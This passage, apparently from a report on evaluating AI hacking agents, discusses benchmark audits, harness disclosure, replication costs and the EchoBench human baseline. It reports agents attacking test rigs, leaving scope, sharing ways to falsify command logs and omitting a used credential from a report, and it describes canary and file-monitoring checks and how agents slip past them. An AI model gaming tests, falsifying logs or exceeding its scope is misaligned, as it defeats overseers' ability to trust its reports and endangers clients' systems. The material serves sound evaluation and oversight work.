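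Leaving the test environment, like the attacks on the test rig that Koyalwar saw, might raise an agent's score, although it would break the rules of an engagement. Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the agreed scope at the university, but someone watched each run and could stop it at any moment.

These incidents don't give a success rate. The 700 agents can't be counted as 700 attempts, because they shared information and so did not attack independently. Companies also have little reason to announce that an agent tried to reach an outside system and failed. To calculate a rate, an evaluator would need to know how many test runs gave agents a possible route to a real organisation, and in how many of those they got in. Siddik points out that neither OpenAI's record nor Anthropic's establishes how often such incidents recur.

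## What audit, replication and practitioners would have to supply

Outsiders can seldom check a vendor's practice score, because vendors rarely publish the targets, the harness and the record of each run together.

### Auditing the benchmark

Someone has to read the code of the targets and graders, because automated checks passed seven VAST configurations that Wan later withdrew. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that hacking benchmarks also need a test environment more secure than anything inside it, with the answers stored out of the agent's reach. They reason that an agent can cheat with the same skill the benchmark tests, so a capable agent may break the software that runs the test if that is easier than breaking the target.

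Auditors can detect leaks by planting canaries, random values hidden in places an agent doesn't need to read to complete the task. If a canary turns up in an agent's output, the agent reached something it shouldn't have, and the auditor discards the score. But an agent can read a file without repeating the canary, so the absence of canaries in its output proves little. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest also monitoring file access from outside the agent's environment, which would catch some of these cases.

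The paper also proposes that an auditor tell agents to cheat on the benchmark and give them a fixed budget, $10,000 in its example. If the agents fail, and an honest solution costs less than that, cheating is probably not the easier route. The paper concedes that this is no guarantee, and the auditor would need to repeat the test whenever a stronger model came out.

The auditor's budget should reflect the cost of the whole evaluation rather than a single run, because agents can share what they learn. A budget of $10,000 is far more than a normal run costs, since Koyalwar's strongest model attacked all 54 of his applications for about $24. But about 1,200 agents shared what they learned during OpenAI's July tests, and $10,000 divided among that many is about $8 each.

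CAISI recommends publishing the logs of runs, or a representative subset if some targets must stay secret. After someone discovered a loophole in SWE-bench, outsiders could use its public logs to check which results the loophole had affected. Logs can also show settings that nobody wrote down. CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only from other evaluators' logs that they had run it without. CAISI also found that AI reviewers judged unintended solutions more reliably when they had the intended one, so it asks benchmark builders to supply solutions in a standard format, on request if necessary.

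Logs can be incomplete, and agents can falsify them. Koyalwar could read the full reasoning of open-weight models, but for closed models he had only summaries, which left out most of what he needed. Gertler and colleagues report that investigators of the July incident found agents sharing ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they had run. About 7% of the logs the investigators examined contained small falsified parts, though they found no case of an agent successfully rewriting earlier entries. An evaluator should therefore record commands where they take effect, using software that the agent can't alter.

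According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, voluntary US government guidance from October 2026 tells evaluators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and recommends independent outside auditors.

### What to disclose about the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" to accompany every published agent score. It has seven parts, and the hacking studies described earlier contain an example of why each one matters:

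| Part | What the card should state | Example from hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Isolation, network access, limits on time and steps | Most of Neo's failures on Argus ended at its $20 limit |
| Tools | Which tools the model has and how it learns of errors | Agents usually failed when Metasploit had no attack for the flaw |
| Context | How much history the model sees and how the harness shortens it | CHYing kept only the ten latest messages |
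| Scheduling | Rules for retrying, handing over and stopping | Neo passed its failures to stronger models |
| Observability | Which logs exist and whether anyone can audit them | One agent's report left out the credential it had used |
| Verification | Checks on the output before submission | ARTEMIS tried to reproduce each finding |
| Governance | Permissions, and points where a person must approve | People at XBOW reviewed every bug bounty report |

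Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components. They separate the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically reach, from the permissions, which govern what it may do without asking. If an agent deletes a client's data without leaving its sandbox, the fault is in the permissions, and repairing the sandbox wouldn't help.

They also cover changing harnesses, since some agents edit their own tools and instructions while they work. They want records of what the developer released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of each run, every important change during it, and the state at the end. Their worked example draws on the documentation of Claude Code, which doesn't produce the last three records by itself.

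Vendors may resist disclosure because the harness is a large part of what they sell. Doyensec couldn't even see which models Aikido and XBOW used. Gertler and colleagues suggest that the public record could omit source code and private prompts, while authorised auditors check the files behind it. They expect leaderboards and large buyers to have the most influence because both can refuse products that lack a record.

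Even a complete card wouldn't show whether a vendor had tuned its harness to the benchmark. Neither proposal's required fields include the number of versions the developer tried on the same targets before publishing the best score. That number would help readers judge how much the score might drop on new targets.

There is still little official guidance on these questions. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results, but no final version appears to have been published. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network, excludes agent evaluations because harness design, sandboxes and reliability raise extra questions. It refers readers to CAISI's draft, among other documents, on these.

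### Replication by an outside team

Zhang and colleagues set a minimum of two models, each run in the same two harnesses, with the tasks, budgets and grading held constant. This is the smallest design that can show whether the models' ranking reverses when the harness changes. Their grid of three models and three harnesses cost about $216.

A hacking version would cost more but remain affordable. Suppose an outside team ran six models in three harnesses, three times each, on 54 applications. That makes 54 passes through the whole set, or 2,916 runs. At $24 to $37 a pass, the cost of Koyalwar's strongest and most expensive open models, the total would be about $1,300 to $2,000. If every run instead used up a $20 limit like ProjectDiscovery's, the total would be about $58,000. The team would also have to check 2,916 logs. Peng and colleagues needed more than 15 people and four months to read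 theirs, so a replication would have to rely on AI reviewers, with people checking a sample.

The team should also use targets that the vendors have never seen, because extra runs on familiar ones do little to show how an agent will perform on the next application. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, has published relevant statistical guidance. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, the guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on a wider population of similar items, and each needs its own calculation. Vendors usually report accuracy on a fixed benchmark, although buyers need something closer to accuracy on the wider population.

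### Models that outsiders cannot test

Safeguards on some of the newest models block such a replication. They stopped Koyalwar from testing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even after he went through a verification process for security researchers.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured the problem on Cybench, with three attempts at each of 39 challenges. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. It might have failed some of those it refused, but two smaller models from the same family, Luna and Terra, scored 79.5% and 65.8%. Ranking the family by these scores would therefore reflect willingness more than skill.

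A refusal counts as a failure for a client who will have the same access as the researcher. But a vendor with special permission from the model's developer may get results that no outsider can reproduce. A regulator can't use a score lowered by refusals as an upper bound, because a criminal might get around the safeguards.

Government testers have better access to models than independent researchers do. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so some results may never become public. Independent researchers would need similar access, along with the right to publish results the developer dislikes.

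Until they have it, they can work with open models. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none of Kassianik and colleagues' challenges and solved 86.4% of them. Open models are therefore good enough to study whether practice scores predict field results at all, though applying the findings to the most capable closed models would still involve some guesswork.

### What testing firms know

Firms that test real companies have information that benchmark builders lack, and the most useful is how often each type of flaw occurs in each type of application. In the earlier example with two hypothetical agents, the buyer's choice depended on whether injection flaws made up more than 60% of the total. If findings were independent, about 370 would be enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. Findings from the same client tend to be similar, so more would be needed, but a firm with thousands of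 tests could easily supply them. Firms now often publish only rankings. They would need to publish counts and include the tests that found nothing.

Practitioners are also the best people to write and correct the list of known flaws in a target. They could judge agents' reports without knowing who wrote them. An organiser would put reports from agents and people into the same format, remove product names and mix them together. Two reviewers would then independently rate each finding's validity and severity. Some reviewers would probably still recognise an agent's style, but blind review would be better than Hacktron assessing its own work. It would also guard against bias from human testers, who now compete with agents for work.

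### EchoBench and its human yardstick

A human baseline gives a score some meaning outside the benchmark. NetSPI's *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools* describes EchoBench, which sets the results of a group of human testers at 100. NetSPI, which sells penetration testing, has not yet published scores for any agent.

The benchmark has five web applications, three public and two private, with 184 known flaws. It compares an agent with people who tested the same application, using four ratios in which 1 means equal to the humans:

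- *F*, the agent's F1 score divided by the humans' score.
- *D*, recall compared separately on easy, moderate and hard flaws.
- *O*, recall compared separately on each OWASP category that applies.
- *Q*, the F1 score at the agent's lower quartile (the level that three quarters of runs exceed) divided by the same figure for the humans.

NetSPI combines these with a geometric mean for the public applications and another for the private ones, then combines the two results in the same way:

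*S* = (*F* × *D* × *O* × *Q*)<sup>1/4</sup>

ECHO = 100 × √(*S*<sub>public</sub> × *S*<sub>private</sub>)

Dividing an agent's score by the human score helps because applications differ so much in difficulty. The humans' average F1 score was 71.2% on one application and 38.9% on another, so an agent that scored 50% on both would reach 0.70 of the human level on the first and exceed it on the second. The division removes much of *T*, the ease of the targets, from the earlier sum. It doesn't remove the model-by-target interaction, because some flaws are much harder for agents than for people, and others are easier.

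A weak component lowers the score less than NetSPI says. According to NetSPI, the geometric mean prevents a strong component from hiding a weak one, and a component near zero pulls the whole score close to zero. But if an agent matches the humans on three components and reaches only 0.1 on the fourth, *S* is 0.1<sup>1/4</sup>, or 0.56. If this happens only on the public applications, the final score is 75. A buyer should therefore read the separate components, which NetSPI promises to publish.

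The human baseline score of 100 comes from associates, junior testers who had six months of training before they tested these applications. On average, they found 57.9% of the known flaws, and 64.6% of their findings were valid. An agent could therefore score 100 even if it missed about two fifths of the known flaws and about a third of its findings were invalid. Nearly all the professionals' findings on the university network were valid, although the targets and marking rules were different.

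One reason to start with associates is that NetSPI already has about 300 of their assessments, nearly 100 of them matched to the list of flaws, and that many assessments by senior consultants would cost far more. Associates also follow the same training programme, which makes the baseline consistent but may give them the same blind spots. Clients normally expect more from a test than unsupervised trainees could deliver.

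The low human baseline matters more because the first version of NetSPI's score caps each component at the human level. An agent that equals the trainees and one that beats senior consultants could both score 100. NetSPI plans to publish uncapped ratios beside the score and to add more experienced testers later. Until then, buyers can use the headline score to tell whether an agent has reached junior level, but not to choose between agents that have.

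The components *Q* and *D* also need care. *Q* mixes an agent's inconsistency with differences in human skill, because it compares the agent's bad runs with the weaker results among many different people. *D* depends partly on only 16 hard flaws. If the associates typically found four of them, each additional one an agent found would raise the agent's ratio for hard flaws by 0.25.

### The missing validation study

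EchoBench compares agents with people on practice applications, so it still can't show whether practice scores predict field results. A study that could would work roughly like this:

1. Choose about 20 agents that a buyer might realistically compare, and freeze their models and harnesses.
2. Run each several times on new generated applications, audit the logs and publish the predicted ranking.
3. Send each agent to several organisations that have agreed to a test, in random order, with someone ready to stop it.
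4. Have practitioners judge the findings blind.
5. Compare the two rankings.

The usual measure for the last step is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* is the number of agents, then without ties

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

With six agents, *ρ* must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Starting from identical rankings, each separate swap of two neighbouring agents adds 2 to Σ*d*². Two swaps therefore lower *ρ* to 1 − 24/210, or 0.886, and a third lowers it to 0.829, which is no longer significant. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study of six agents would detect it at most about one time in five.

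With 20 agents, the threshold for significance drops to about 0.45, and the study would detect a true correlation of 0.6 about four times in five. But a significant result only rules out a correlation of zero. An observed correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.75, which is too wide to be of much use to a buyer. Ruling out a true correlation below 0.5 would require an observed correlation of about 0.78.

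Each agent also needs several engagements. Suppose lasting differences between agents and the luck of a single engagement contribute equally to the variation in field results. If the true correlation is 0.7, one engagement per agent would produce an observed correlation of about 0.49 on average, and four would raise it to about 0.63.

Counting missed flaws on real systems is the hardest part. The organisers could pool every valid finding from agents and people, then use the overlap between testers to estimate how many flaws everyone missed. If one tester finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They found 25 between them, so about five remain undiscovered. This assumes that the testers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both tend to overlook the same flaws, the true total is higher.

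The study should measure harm separately from findings. Ho tried this in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project that tested four models on a business website and a simulated water treatment plant. Claude Haiku found the most flaws, 15 of the 21 known, but during its run the plant passed only 17% of the checks for normal operation. The other three models caused no failures there and found at most two of its ten flaws. Ho ran each model only once on each target, so the results demonstrate the scoring method rather than rank the models.

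Tests on generated applications should be compared with a simpler predictor. In the study by Luo and colleagues, scores on a general test of language models correlated at up to 0.89 with success at breaching servers. If such scores predicted field results just as well as tests on generated applications, those tests would add nothing to the forecast, though they might still help developers find faults in their agents.

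### Cost, confidentiality and conflicts of interest

The study needs 80 engagements, four for each of 20 agents. These would cost $320,000 at the $4,000 per test in Doyensec's comparison. Review would take roughly 1,100 hours if two reviewers each spent seven hours on every engagement, the time Doyensec's reviewer spent on XBOW's Fider findings. A university group might struggle to pay for this, but a government agency or several vendors together could.

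Testing the same organisation repeatedly is more awkward, because an owner who learns of a critical flaw from the first agent can't reasonably leave it open for the other seven. Each of the ten organisations would host eight agents, so most tests would probably have to use private copies of its systems, restored after each agent. The copies would leave out the organisation's defenders and ordinary traffic, so the study would also need some tests on live systems, perhaps with all the agents working in the same week.

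Clients will also worry about confidentiality. An agent sends what it finds to the company that runs its model, and that could include customer records. Running an open model on the client's own machines avoids this. The organisers could publish totals by type of flaw, without naming anyone, after the owner has made repairs. According to Edwards, CAISI has an agreement with the non-profit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, but this is still research.

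The organisations best placed to run the study all have an interest in the result. Agent vendors want high scores to predict performance in the field, and firms that sell human testing may prefer that they don't. Aikido could decide whether to publish Doyensec's comparison in full, so an unfavourable result might never have appeared. Competing vendors could pay into a common fund, agree on the analysis in advance and give up any right to block publication. Because they compete, each would have a reason to look for mistakes that favoured the others.

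### Open targets or secret ones

Public targets let outsiders find faults, as they did with Argus and CVE-Bench. But developers can train on public targets, deliberately or not, which makes the scores meaningless. Secret targets avoid this, but their faults may go unnoticed for years.

Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, favours keeping tests secret. Its head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so governments need their own. Scale has a commercial interest in selling such tests, but the same concern led NIST to start a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see. It begins with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Hacking targets would be harder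 to keep secret, because a closed model's developer can see what the agent reads unless a contract or technical safeguard prevents it.

A sensible compromise is to keep each set of targets secret for one round of testing, then publish it with its solutions and logs and use a new set for the next round. Outsiders could then find the faults, but only after the scores had come out. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest keeping some tasks the same from year to year so that readers can follow the trend.

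Generated applications suit this plan because new ones are easy to produce. But a new application isn't fully unseen if developers already know the generator, because an agent could learn features that the generator reuses, such as VAST's shared workflow. The organisers would have to change the generator too, or use several.

EchoBench includes both public and private applications. If an agent comes much closer to the human level on the public applications than on the private ones, it may be relying on things it learned in training. Comparing agents with humans helps to rule out that the public applications are just easier. But EchoBench has only three public applications and two private ones, so a single unusual application could produce the same pattern.
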